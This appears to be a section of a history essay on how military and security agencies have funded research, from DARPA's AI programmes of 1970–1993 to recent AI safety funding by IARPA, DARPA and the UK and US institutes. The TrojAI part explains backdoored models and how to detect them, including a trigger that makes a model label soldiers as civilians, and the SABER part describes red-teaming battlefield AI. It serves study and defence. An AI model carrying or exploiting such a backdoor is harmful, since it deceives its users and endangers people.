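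Both in the 1970s and during the later cuts, researchers who lost federal money published less, and some patented more. But the later cuts were temporary and affected one narrow field at a time, and the publication data came from a database that mainly covers biomedicine. The federal money in the later study was also mostly civilian, so the study shows what happens when a company replaces the government as funder, but not what happens when NSF replaces the Navy.

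On at least one measure, the Pentagon is more like a civilian agency than a company. *Federal Funding and the Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity* (Corredoira, Goldfarb and Shi, 2017) traced chains of patents that cite one another. Federally funded patents were more likely to start long, active chains, but the difference appeared only among the most influential patents. These came mainly from universities and academic medical centres funded by the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services or NSF. Military funding could evidently support research with wide consequences, at least at universities.

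### How much it costs to change a scientist's subject

Most arguments about military patronage assume that scientists will change their research topics to get funding. Kyle Myers tested this assumption in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) with data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists usually propose their own topics to NIH, but the agency also sets aside money for subjects it has chosen and publishes calls for research on them. Myers compared the text of these calls with each scientist's earlier publications to measure how much the scientist would have to change topics. He then looked at who applied and how much more money it took to attract scientists whose work was less similar to the call.

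In a simplified example with invented numbers, a call offers grants of $1 million and one applicant in five succeeds, so an application is worth $200,000 on average. That is just enough to attract Anna, whose work is one step away from the subject. Ben works two steps away and will not apply until the grant reaches $1.5 million, which makes an application worth $300,000. The extra step therefore costs $100,000 in expected money, so Ben needs 50% more than Anna. The elasticity in Myers's title expresses the same idea in percentages. It measures how far scientists move for a given percentage increase in the money on offer.

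Myers found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get researchers to change direction even slightly. Babina and colleagues cite his work as evidence that researchers' direction is "relatively insensitive" to funding. This counts against any version of the distortion thesis in which the services persuaded established physicists to give up the questions they cared about. Persuading them would have been expensive, and Townes, for example, continued to pursue the research he wanted to do.

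A patron can avoid having to persuade researchers to change subject by choosing people who already work close to the one it wants studied, as the services did with proposals from Stanford and ARPA did with its three AI laboratories. Students are even easier to recruit because they have no earlier publications to move away from, so a patron that funds them can change a field in ten or fifteen years without persuading established researchers to switch. The difficulty of changing subject also fits the 1970s results, since a young scientist who loses a patron may find it easier to take an industry job that uses the same skills than to start again in a field with civilian money.

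Myers's estimate probably doesn't apply equally to every field. A biomedical scientist can easily ignore one NIH call because they can still apply to NIH with their own idea, but an oceanographer who turned down the Navy in 1955 might have had no ship. When scientists have fewer other funders, a sponsor can pay less to get them to change direction, so the military's influence on established scientists should have been greatest in ocean science and the more expensive parts of computing.

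Funding can influence the direction of research long after it ends. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat found that OSRD's contracts during the Second World War permanently shifted American invention towards the technologies they funded, including electronics and communications. The effects were still growing in 1970, more than twenty years after OSRD closed. Gross and Sampat attribute this to the advantages that inventors and companies gained from working near one another, rather than to continued public spending. The two causes are difficult to separate, because the armed services kept buying electronics throughout those years. Electronics companies could also sell to other customers, but a university physicist who lost a Navy contract in 1970 had to find another funder.

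## Artificial intelligence under military milestones, 1970–1993

When the Pentagon cut its university contracts in the 1970s, AI researchers kept their main patron, ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972. In 1984 it still provided about half of federal funding for basic AI research and nine tenths for applied AI research. In the 1960s its officials had picked a few laboratories and largely left them alone, but from the early 1970s they asked for written milestones, military uses and test results. Because the patron and many of the leading researchers stayed the same while the terms changed, these years are fairly good evidence of how funding terms affect a field, although cheaper computers and changing military budgets may also have affected it.

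### Did the Mansfield Amendment cause the squeeze?

Online histories of AI often describe a "first AI winter" between 1974 and 1980, when funding supposedly collapsed. They usually attribute this to a critical British report of 1973 and the Mansfield Amendment. The National Research Council considers the amendment the most important outside influence on the turn to applied work.

The timing gives little support to the idea that Section 203 reduced ARPA's funding for AI. The section's strict wording covered only fiscal 1970, and ARPA disqualified none of its projects under it. The National Research Council found that the flow of AI money to Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". Lawrence Roberts, who became director of ARPA's computing office (IPTO) in 1969, started a large new programme on speech in 1971. According to *A Note on the Changing Faces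 of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025), he later recalled that nobody had cut his basic research budget and that the agency had found extra money for applications.

The cuts to basic research began five years after Congress had weakened the amendment. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's main AI programme of the 1980s, reports that IPTO spent about 60 per cent of its money on basic research and 40 per cent on applied research at the start of the 1970s. Between 1975 and 1977 the proportions roughly reversed while the total stayed flat, so basic research lost about a third of its money.

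The law affected how officials described their work. Roberts remembered "considerable paperwork" and submissions to Congress that stressed AI's possible impact more than its theory. The law may also have frightened people more than its text justified. Roland and Shiman, who interviewed many of the officials, wrongly describe it as a ban on basic research.

Thomas Haigh doubts that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. In Communications of the ACM, he points out that the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership is a poor measure of funding, since joining a society costs little. But the growth does suggest that the trouble was concentrated in the few laboratories that had received ARPA's large contracts, whose members gave most of the keynotes and wrote most of the memoirs.

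### Licklider returns

J. C. R. Licklider, IPTO's first director, came back to run the office in January 1974 and found that he could start much less than before. Telepolis quotes his complaint that for Stephen Lukasik, by then ARPA's director, a proposal "is not a proposal unless its got milestones". Licklider thought a proposal from Stanford was full of good ideas, but Stanford had to restructure it completely because it had no milestones. Les Earnest, who helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, said years later that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". He was right, though a researcher can still promise to report by a certain date whether an approach is working.

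Lukasik told DARPA (2007) that he had been the agency's director in practice for about a year before his formal appointment in April 1971. He therefore took charge around the time Section 203 was in force, and his preference for milestones could have been a response to it.

That explanation works less well for his successor, George Heilmeier, who took over around the start of 1975. Heilmeier, an electrical engineer, had developed liquid crystal displays at the electronics company RCA. He had then worked in the Pentagon's research directorate under John Foster, who had argued against Mansfield in 1969 and who, Heilmeier said, taught him what technology could do for national security. Heilmeier's insistence on military results may well have come from the Pentagon's own research managers, who had never wanted the amendment.

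### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier read every order that committed the agency's money, which some earlier directors had stopped doing. He expected each one to answer a set of questions that he called the catechism. As he recalled them for DARPA (2007), they were, in substance:

- What are you trying to do? (No jargon.)
- How do people do it now, and what are the limits of that?
- What is new in your approach, and why might it succeed?
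- If it succeeds completely, what difference will it make to national security?
- What are the risks, and how will you reduce them?
- How long will it take, what will it cost, and what are the "midterm and final exams"?

Roland and Shiman give a different list of six questions, with more about measuring progress and nothing about national security. DARPA's current official version, *The Heilmeier Catechism*, has eight questions, including a general one about what difference success would make but none specifically about national security. Nearly all of these questions are ordinary project management that a civilian agency could use unchanged, and only the one about national security depends on who funds the work.

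AI researchers took Heilmeier's questions badly. He remembered one visitor telling him that his job was just to get them the money, not to ask about results. He thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon", and he mocked DARPA as "NSF West". He was willing to pay for AI with a visible use, and Roland and Shiman mention a simulated Navy command centre and computers designed to run the AI language LISP.

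In April 1975 Licklider wrote to the researchers he funded that DARPA's leadership was devaluing basic research in favour of solving the Pentagon's pressing problems one at a time. He reported strong pressure to redirect the university AI groups towards problems with real military validity, and he worried that work without a military "buyer" would lose support. IPTO directors had usually chosen their own successors, but when Licklider left that year, Heilmeier appointed David Russell, an Army colonel with a doctorate in physics.

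Licklider later partly blamed himself. He thought Heilmeier wanted to understand AI the way a physicist understands a display, and that he himself should have explained it more patiently. Heilmeier went on to promote AI at Texas Instruments.

Robert Kahn, who ran IPTO's networking projects, had no such trouble. He and Heilmeier had been graduate students together at Princeton, which must have helped, but he also had working networks that the armed services were starting to use. A network engineer could say in advance what the next test would be, while a researcher studying how a computer might represent common sense often could not. The same questions were therefore much harder to answer for some kinds of research than for others, whatever their military value.

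In an interview that Telepolis quotes, Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon said that some DARPA officials in these years treated applications as a tactic for keeping basic research alive, while others thought it was time for the scientists to deliver. Both groups would have written similar documents for Congress, so the documents alone can't show how much the research changed.

### Speech Understanding Research, 1971–1976

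The speech programme that Roberts started in 1971 was the first large test of numerical targets in AI. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. According to Roberts, its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, said that making a computer understand human speech was impossible. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anybody. An advisory group that included Newell and Licklider proposed something more modest:

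- The system would accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from a number of speakers in a quiet room.
- It would know 1,000 words and deal with one restricted subject.
- It would misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences.
- It would use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.
- It would be working within five years.

The error target applied to meaning, so a system could get a small word wrong and still pass if it interpreted the request correctly. The computing target was generous and would have given a machine running a million instructions a second five minutes to process each second of speech.

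ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts intended a second five-year project to follow. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation and the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN).

Carnegie Mellon built two systems on very different principles. Hearsay-II used separate programs for sounds, words, grammar and so on. Each program read a shared store of guesses, called a blackboard, and added its own, so a confident guess about one word could help identify its neighbours. Hearsay-II interpreted about 90 per cent of its test sentences correctly.

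Harpy's designers combined its vocabulary, pronunciations and grammar in advance into one large network, in which every path was a sentence the system could accept. The program matched incoming speech against this network, keeping only the most promising paths at each moment. In the final tests of 1976, it had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misinterpreted about 5 per cent of sentences. It needed about 28 million instructions for each second of speech, less than a tenth of the number allowed.

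BBN's system, HWIM (for "Hear What I Mean"), understood fewer than half of its test sentences, and the joint system from SRI and the System Development Corporation never went through the tests. But BBN had chosen a harder task. How hard speech is to recognise depends less on vocabulary size than on how many words could come next. Harpy's grammar allowed about 33 words on average at each point, and BBN's allowed several times as many. The targets fixed the vocabulary but let each group choose its own grammar, so Harpy's success and BBN's failure are not strictly comparable. The National Research Council confirms that nobody had worked out the details of testing at the start, and that the results caused a bitter argument.

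### Why the money stopped

DARPA ended the programme in 1976 without paying for the second five years. Roland and Shiman write that Heilmeier cut speech research because it had missed its benchmarks. Licklider maintained that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Judging by Harpy's figures, he was right about the objectives. He was probably also right about the device, because a computer running a million instructions a second would have needed nearly half a minute to process each second of speech, which is too slow for conversation.

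Marvin Denicoff, who supported computer science at the Office of Naval Research, gave a more political explanation. In his account, quoted by Telepolis, Heilmeier wanted to get rid of AI and asked the Jasons, a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon, to examine the field. After a fight he settled for "one pound of flesh", which was speech research. Denicoff was a partisan of the programme and later persuaded Kahn to pay for a study of what it had achieved. Still, his story fits the odd fact that the part of AI that lost its money had the clearest targets and at least one system that met them.

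Researchers free to set their own course might have avoided such exposure. In 1985, AI researcher Mark Stefik saw the episode as a warning against imposing short-term goals on an immature field. But with those targets, researchers built two working systems in five years from almost nothing, which they might not have done under a loosely managed grant.

### Which ideas lasted

Other AI researchers used the blackboard architecture for problems unrelated to speech. A statistical method also remained in use and proved more important, although most of Carnegie Mellon's AI researchers had thought it misguided.

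James and Janet Baker, two graduate students there, ignored what a speaker might be trying to say. Their program, DRAGON, a forerunner of Harpy, used a hidden Markov model. In such a model, speech is a chain of hidden states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, which correspond to parts of words, and each state produces a sound o that the microphone records. The probability of one particular chain together with the recorded sounds is

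P(s₁)P(o₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁)P(o₂|s₂) × P(s₃|s₂)P(o₃|s₃) × …

The program estimates these probabilities from recordings and text, then searches for the chain with the largest product. It needs no rules about meaning. Some of the theory came from mathematicians at the Pentagon's Institute for Defense Analyses, so the idea had military roots outside AI.

IBM hired the Bakers in 1975, and their software there took about an hour to decode a sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and won DARPA contracts from 1986. In 1997, 21 years after the original programme closed, the company sold a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM had kept its own speech group going throughout. By the late 1970s, a promising method could survive losing its military funding, which had hardly been possible for AI in 1965.

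### A civilian council makes deeper cuts

In Britain, a civilian body, the Science Research Council, funded AI research. In 1972 it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, to review the field, and it published his report the next year with some replies. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain. He objected to work meant to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence, especially the work on robots. The government then ended support for AI research in most British universities.

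Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report to justify taking money away from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. If so, British AI suffered partly from a local quarrel. The case still shows that a funder with no military purposes could withdraw support when AI researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. The British council cut its support more sharply than DARPA did.

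The two patrons wanted different things. Lighthill asked whether the science had produced what its advocates had promised. Heilmeier asked that too, but he also moved money towards command centres and other things the services could use. Military patronage probably had little to do with the demand for results, but it strongly influenced which results were demanded.

The comparison is imperfect because the British report may have influenced the Americans. According to the National Research Council, the report led the Pentagon to set up its own panel, which raised some of the same doubts and informed Heilmeier's thinking. DARPA then shifted money out of robotics, which hurt SRI badly. But Saul Amarel, who directed IPTO in the 1980s, said the report "didn't affect this country".

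### Strategic Computing

Kahn became IPTO's director in 1979 on the condition that its budget would grow, and he began restoring basic research. He believed that chips, parallel computers (which split a problem among many processors) and AI were ready for rapid progress. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year plan for a "Fifth Generation" of intelligent computers. Robert Cooper, DARPA's new director, used the Japanese threat and the Reagan administration's military build-up to win Congress's support for a much larger version of Kahn's plan.

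The result was Strategic Computing, on which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Kahn drew it as a pyramid, with infrastructure such as a shared chip-making service at the bottom, followed by microelectronics, computer design and AI, and machine intelligence at the top. Advances were supposed to flow upwards until machines could see, hear, speak and reason, so every layer had to work at about the same time. If five layers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only about one time in three.

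About 60 per cent of the money went to industry. Of the 30 main contractors for software and AI, more than 20 were established defence companies. The National Research Council's figures show how federal spending on AI changed:

| Federal AI funding | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44.1 million | $86.0 million |
| DARPA's part of this | $21.6 million | $36.0 million |
| Applied research | $61.5 million | $188.0 million |
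| DARPA's part of this | $56.0 million | $151.0 million |
| Applied share of total | 58% | 69% |

The applied share rose in these years, but spending on basic research nearly doubled. The labels are partly arbitrary, however, and an official could have called the same project basic or applied depending on what Congress wanted to hear.

### The vehicle, the pilot's assistant and the fleet

DARPA chose one application for each service, partly to interest the services in AI. The Army's was a vehicle that could drive itself. The Army had shown little interest in such a vehicle, but IPTO's staff believed that seeing one move would change that. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that led the project, pressed DARPA for exact intermediate goals and then, Gilliam writes, met them with as little new technology as possible. University researchers wrote vision programs that were interesting as research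 but often failed in a moving vehicle.

DARPA abandoned its Autonomous Land Vehicle at the end of 1987. It had also been funding Navlab, a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon, where the same people wrote the vision software and had to make the van work. Later research on self-driving cars built on that project.

The Air Force actually wanted its application, the Pilot's Associate, which was to advise a fighter pilot in combat. It relied on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of if-then rules collected from human specialists. The official in charge thought the work was going well until DARPA demanded a mature prototype too early. His team had to build a less intelligent system than it could have with more time.

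DARPA funded two battle management projects for the Navy, one for individual ships and one for a whole fleet. The fleet project produced expert systems for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, including one that tracked which ships were ready for which tasks. This tracking was a much narrower job than driving across open country, and programmers could write down the rules that Navy staff already used to do it.

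Supporters of DARPA's AI spending often point to a different system, DART, which helped plan troop and equipment movements for the Gulf War of 1990–91. An American AI association paraphrased a former head of the agency as saying that DART "justified ARPA's entire investment" in AI. The statement is second-hand and comes from people with an interest in the budget, and the National Research Council did not try to check it.

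### Roland and Shiman's verdict

Roland and Shiman conclude that "the connection failed" in Strategic Computing. DARPA developed some remarkable technology in the separate layers, especially parallel computers, but never joined the layers into the machine intelligence it had promised. Its leaders dropped that goal and redirected the effort to high-performance computing for scientific problems such as weather prediction. Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (*Communications of the ACM*), quotes Roland and Shiman's statement that DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet".

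DARPA commissioned the two historians' own book, and its agents spent months insisting on a manuscript the agency found acceptable, while the historians' employer, Duke University, insisted that they report what they found. A new office director then cancelled the contract, reasoning that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. The historians never got full access to the records. Roland finished the book without DARPA's money, which makes the verdict easier to trust, though the dispute may have soured him a little.

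Some researchers had warned of the failure. At a 1984 conference, as companies selling expert systems multiplied, Drew McDermott of Yale said that inflated expectations could end in disaster. In his worst case, the autonomous vehicles would not roll, Japan's project would go nowhere, the new companies would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to avoid mentioning AI. Haigh thinks roughly this happened by the end of the decade, and calls it the real AI winter.

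Military milestones can explain only part of that collapse. Expert systems were expensive to maintain. DEC, the computer company with the most famous one, employed 59 technical staff in 1989 to look after its systems. The makers of specialized LISP computers lost their market to cheaper workstations. Japan's project, run by a civilian ministry, also disappointed. Any funder that promised general intelligence from the methods of 1983 would probably have failed, but DARPA contributed to the collapse by making the promise so large and tying it to vehicles and cockpits.

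### The end of the informal contract

A change in the law also altered how DARPA awarded money. In the 1960s an IPTO director could telephone a researcher, agree on a project and approve the proposal almost as soon as it arrived. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 required agencies to open far more contracts to competition and limited contact between officials and possible contractors. Related legislation made agencies advertise purchases above $10,000.

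This made it harder for programme managers to do what they did best, working out a plan with the people who would carry it out. Ronald Ohlander, who ran DARPA's research on computer vision, could bring researchers together to discuss his plan for the vehicle project but could not discuss who would do which part, because they were now competitors. He divided the work into two phases so that he could drop weak contractors after two years. His budget had grown from $14 million to $55 million, and he thought the extra money was worth the extra paperwork. Paul Losleben, another manager, disagreed, saying that with twice his former budget "I was accomplishing less".

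Alexander McKenzie worked at BBN on the Arpanet, the network that preceded the Internet. He recalled that the firm picked a suitable computer without holding a formal competition, which would have added three months. BBN delivered the first working equipment nine months after winning the contract.

All of these witnesses had done well under the old system. Departments that IPTO did not favour had complained for years of being overlooked, and they would have had less reason to miss the telephone calls. A count of the universities that won DARPA computing contracts before and after 1984 would show whether the law opened the field to them. In any case, Congress wrote the law for the whole government, so a civilian research agency that worked as informally as IPTO would have faced the same problem.

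Managers also found ways to avoid issuing detailed specifications. Stephen Squires of DARPA devised a solicitation that invited ideas in a general area, which someone described as a cross between a request for proposals "and a fishing expedition". It developed into the Broad Agency Announcement, which DARPA still uses.

### What shared tests did to the field

When DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984, its managers remembered the argument over Harpy. This time they and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Every year DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, gave all the groups the same carefully prepared material. The usual score was the word error rate,

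(S + D + I) / N,

where N is the number of words the speaker said, S is the number the program got wrong, D the number it missed and I the number it inserted. In 1992 a DARPA grant helped to set up a consortium at the University of Pennsylvania that distributed recordings and texts, so that other groups could train their programs on the same data.

The tests made the field more open to groups outside IPTO's circle. AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory took part alongside DARPA's contractors, and they could show that their methods worked with scores that rivals could not easily dismiss. Successful techniques spread to every participant and soon reached commercial products.

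Speech recognition and the self-driving vehicle both had milestones, but speech recognition progressed well while the vehicle stalled, probably because of who set the tests and how many groups took them. Martin Marietta negotiated its own goals and had no competitor on the same course. Its vehicle could also complete a planned route with methods that would be useless on another road, so a successful demonstration revealed little about whether it could drive elsewhere. In speech recognition, a separate agency prepared the test sentences and many groups ran their systems on them. A low error rate on new recordings was also close to what a user would want.

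The National Research Council suggests that the speech tests may have narrowed the range of approaches, and critics saw them as a sign that DARPA had turned away from basic research. A group whose new idea would score worse for five years had little reason to enter a yearly contest, and its sponsor had little reason to wait for the idea to improve. The Bakers began in 1970 with a method that most AI researchers at their own university did not believe in. By the 1990s nearly everyone in the contest was using some version of it, and a student who doubted it would have had trouble finding a group to join.

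## Security bodies that fund AI safety research, 2015–2026

In 2020, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began running a contest for an American intelligence agency in which research teams competed to detect sabotaged AI models. The contest was similar to the speech tests that NIST prepared for DARPA in the 1980s, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards. Detecting sabotaged models counts as AI safety research, which covers harm from misuse and failure as well as from unintended goals.

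Public funding for this research comes from military, intelligence and civilian bodies. DARPA is part of the Pentagon. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does a similar job for the intelligence agencies and reports to the Director of National Intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute is a civilian institute with a security mission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, a civilian agency, but also works with security agencies.

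DARPA started first, in 2016, when it asked for AI systems that could explain their decisions to users such as intelligence analysts. It funded that research from 2017 to 2021. In 2019 it called for defences against inputs designed to deceive a model. Researchers in both programmes published papers and released software. DARPA's current programme, SABER, is much more closely tied to weapons.

### IARPA's search for sabotaged models

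A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that only a particular trigger activates. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians. A saboteur could train it to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the trigger rarely turns up by chance.

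IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019, published the call for proposals that May and started work in 2020. In 2022 it added a second phase to cover more kinds of AI and to remove trojans as well as detect them. The final report appeared in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026 (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026). Reese managed the programme.

Intelligence agencies often get models from outside suppliers or build on public ones, so they cannot inspect the training data. IARPA therefore asked for ways to examine a finished model and left out methods for finding poisoned data before training. A company that trains its own models might well have preferred research on screening the data instead.

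The teams included SRI, which built the robot Shakey, and universities such as Purdue and Indiana. They submitted their detectors as software. NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen, posted the scores on a public leaderboard and released data that anyone could use.

The teams settled on two approaches. In weight analysis, a detector looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the model, without running it. This is fast but works poorly on large models. In trigger inversion, the detector works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues think this was arguably the more successful of the two, though it needs far more computing.

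Trojan detectors are often scored by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In one round on language models, four teams' best detectors scored 1. Evaluators then tried them on a dozen models that NIST had built but left out of the official test because they did not meet its criteria. The scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly 0.5. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, a similar check had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

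So a perfect score on the leaderboard could mean much less than it appeared to. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that detectors easily became too closely fitted to a particular round, and that moving a method from images to language took a lot of work. They also report that nobody found a way to remove a trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance. The programme did not test models with more than seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), although the leading companies' models are far larger. Nor did it test systems that reason at length or agents that act on their own.

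Models that nobody has sabotaged often still develop weaknesses by learning a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" because someone could exploit them as they would a planted trojan. They report that some of the detection methods IARPA funded to protect against sabotage can also help to find and fix these ordinary mistakes.

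Peraton's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* credits TrojAI with more than 150 academic publications and reports that the Alan Turing Institute in London used the program's data. Peraton was one of the contractors, so it had a reason to praise the program. Reese and colleagues confirm that researchers in other countries used the data, but they had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers.

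### DARPA's attacks on battlefield AI

DARPA opened its SABER programme in March 2025. In the call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA sought tools for a "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Bastian (2025), the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, told applicants that nobody knew the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems because researchers had hardly tested attacks on them outside the laboratory.

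The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months on a self-driving ground vehicle and nine on a small drone, running four one-week experiments on each. Proposals were due in May 2025, so DARPA can't have final results before mid-2027.

DARPA measures the red team's success with the formula

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. R should be 40 per cent above its starting value by the ninth month. Suppose the weights are equal and the team begins with P = 0.8, T = 0.7 and C = 0.6, which average 0.7. To reach the target, it must bring the average down to 0.5. It could do this by making the attack more damaging, or by leaving P at 0.8 and making the same attack quicker and cheaper, with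 T = 0.4 and C = 0.3.

The score therefore measures how good the attackers are. Somebody else would have to repair the vehicle or the drone afterwards. SABER fits the definition of AI safety research because it concerns failures that could kill people, but it is a borderline case because one intended result is a more dependable weapon. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the programme (2025) confirms that language models are outside its scope. The agency is interested in systems that interpret sensor data, which it expects the armed services to use soon.

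DARPA judges proposals first on scientific merit, then on their contribution and relevance to its mission, and last on whether the costs and timetable are realistic. The lead organisation must be American and able to store secret material, and at least three of its managers must be citizens with security clearances. DARPA expects the work to range from unclassified to secret, and it sends the guide explaining what is classified only to eligible organisations that request it.

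This arrangement is much less open than TrojAI, where a graduate student anywhere could download the data and try to beat the leaders. Both sponsors are security agencies in the strict sense, and both programmes concern attacks on AI models. TrojAI was probably more open because its evaluators built sabotaged models for the contest, whereas SABER's red team is looking for weaknesses in equipment that soldiers may use.

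### The British institute changes its name

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), and ministers' statements in the following days describe these changes:

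| Topic | After the change of name |
|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | Dropped as a focus |
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks | Kept |
| Harm from the models themselves, without a malicious user | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Given a new criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office |
| Assessing risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory | Added |

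Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and a list of excluded subjects. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. If he was right, the institute gave up little when it dropped bias and free speech as subjects, and the new name mainly described what it was already doing.

UKAuthority reported that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, was disappointed because he thought the government was turning away from safety and towards national security. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI inside the defence and security services. The press release mentions only assessing the risks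 of such systems, so AI Now's reading was more a forecast than a description.

The third row of the table is the most important for AI safety researchers, many of whom worry about systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Ten days after the announcement, a ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and called the institute critical to dealing with these risks. The institute's later spending supports the statement, since its largest grant programme is about risks from the models themselves.

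The institute kept the word "safety" in its mission for a little while after dropping it from its name. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, a notice from later in 2025, describes the mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety" of advanced AI. The current government page, *AI Security Institute*, refers instead to "a scientific understanding of the risks" and adds that the institute develops and tests ways of reducing them. The new wording is broad enough to cover everything in the old one.

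The institute has also moved from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister. Both are civilian departments. In the October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said the institute had over a hundred technical experts and called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority".

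### What the British institute pays for

The AI Security Institute has run three main grant programmes: Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. The institute sets out the terms of the first two in *Grants* and those of the third in *The Alignment Project*.

| Programme | Announced | Awards | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | 20 projects, about £4 million in all | Effects of AI on health care, energy, finance and other systems |
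| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Cyber-attacks, misuse, protecting safeguards and critical services |
| Alignment Project | 2025 | Over 60 projects, over £27 million in all | Keeping AI systems from acting against people's intentions |

The £4 million figure comes from *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026). The government announced those grants before the institute was renamed, and the projects continued afterwards. The Challenge Fund opened three weeks after Kyle's speech, and its topics are closer to ordinary security work, but the institute also welcomed proposals on other subjects relevant to safe AI.

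The institute's staff help shape Challenge Fund projects. Applicants first send a short expression of interest. Those who pass then spend about two weeks revising the full proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute, which decides within four weeks. Successful applicants attend regular progress meetings, and the institute normally pays them monthly in arrears, once they have reported on their milestones. IPTO directors in the 1960s had similar conversations with applicants about their proposals, but their payment terms were probably different.

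The institute also asks applicants to propose research that would not happen without its money. Historians ask the same counterfactual question about military funding, but applicants have an incentive to say that their work depends on the grant. The institute would learn more by tracking whether rejected applicants do the research anyway.

The Alignment Project is nearly seven times as large as the Systemic Safety Grants. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks how people can prevent an AI system from doing things that threaten "our collective security", even if it tries to, and how they can design systems that don't try in the first place. Apart from the phrase about security, an AI safety charity could have asked either question in the same words.

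*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in thirteen succeeded, and the average award was around £450,000. The winners work in eight countries and in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. An expert board advises the project, and the institute can assign one of its own researchers to help a team. The institute accepts applicants from so many countries that it could hardly impose clearance rules like SABER's.

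The institute, a security body, chose the research questions, but companies and charities provided a good part of the money. The coalition behind the project also includes government bodies in Canada and Australia, British science agencies, and companies such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that OpenAI alone committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the awards. OpenAI's products are among the systems the research is meant to make safe.

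In March 2026 applicants were expecting a second round that summer. The institute has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants. Most of the projects are too recent to have produced scientific results. The institute's own researchers publish openly, including a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. Persuasion is not an obviously military subject, so they evidently study more than weapons and crime under the institute's new name.

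### The American institute drops "safety" too

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still testing systems for safety and vulnerabilities. The centre remains part of NIST and is industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). It is therefore mainly a tester and adviser, and only to a small extent a funder of research like the British institute.

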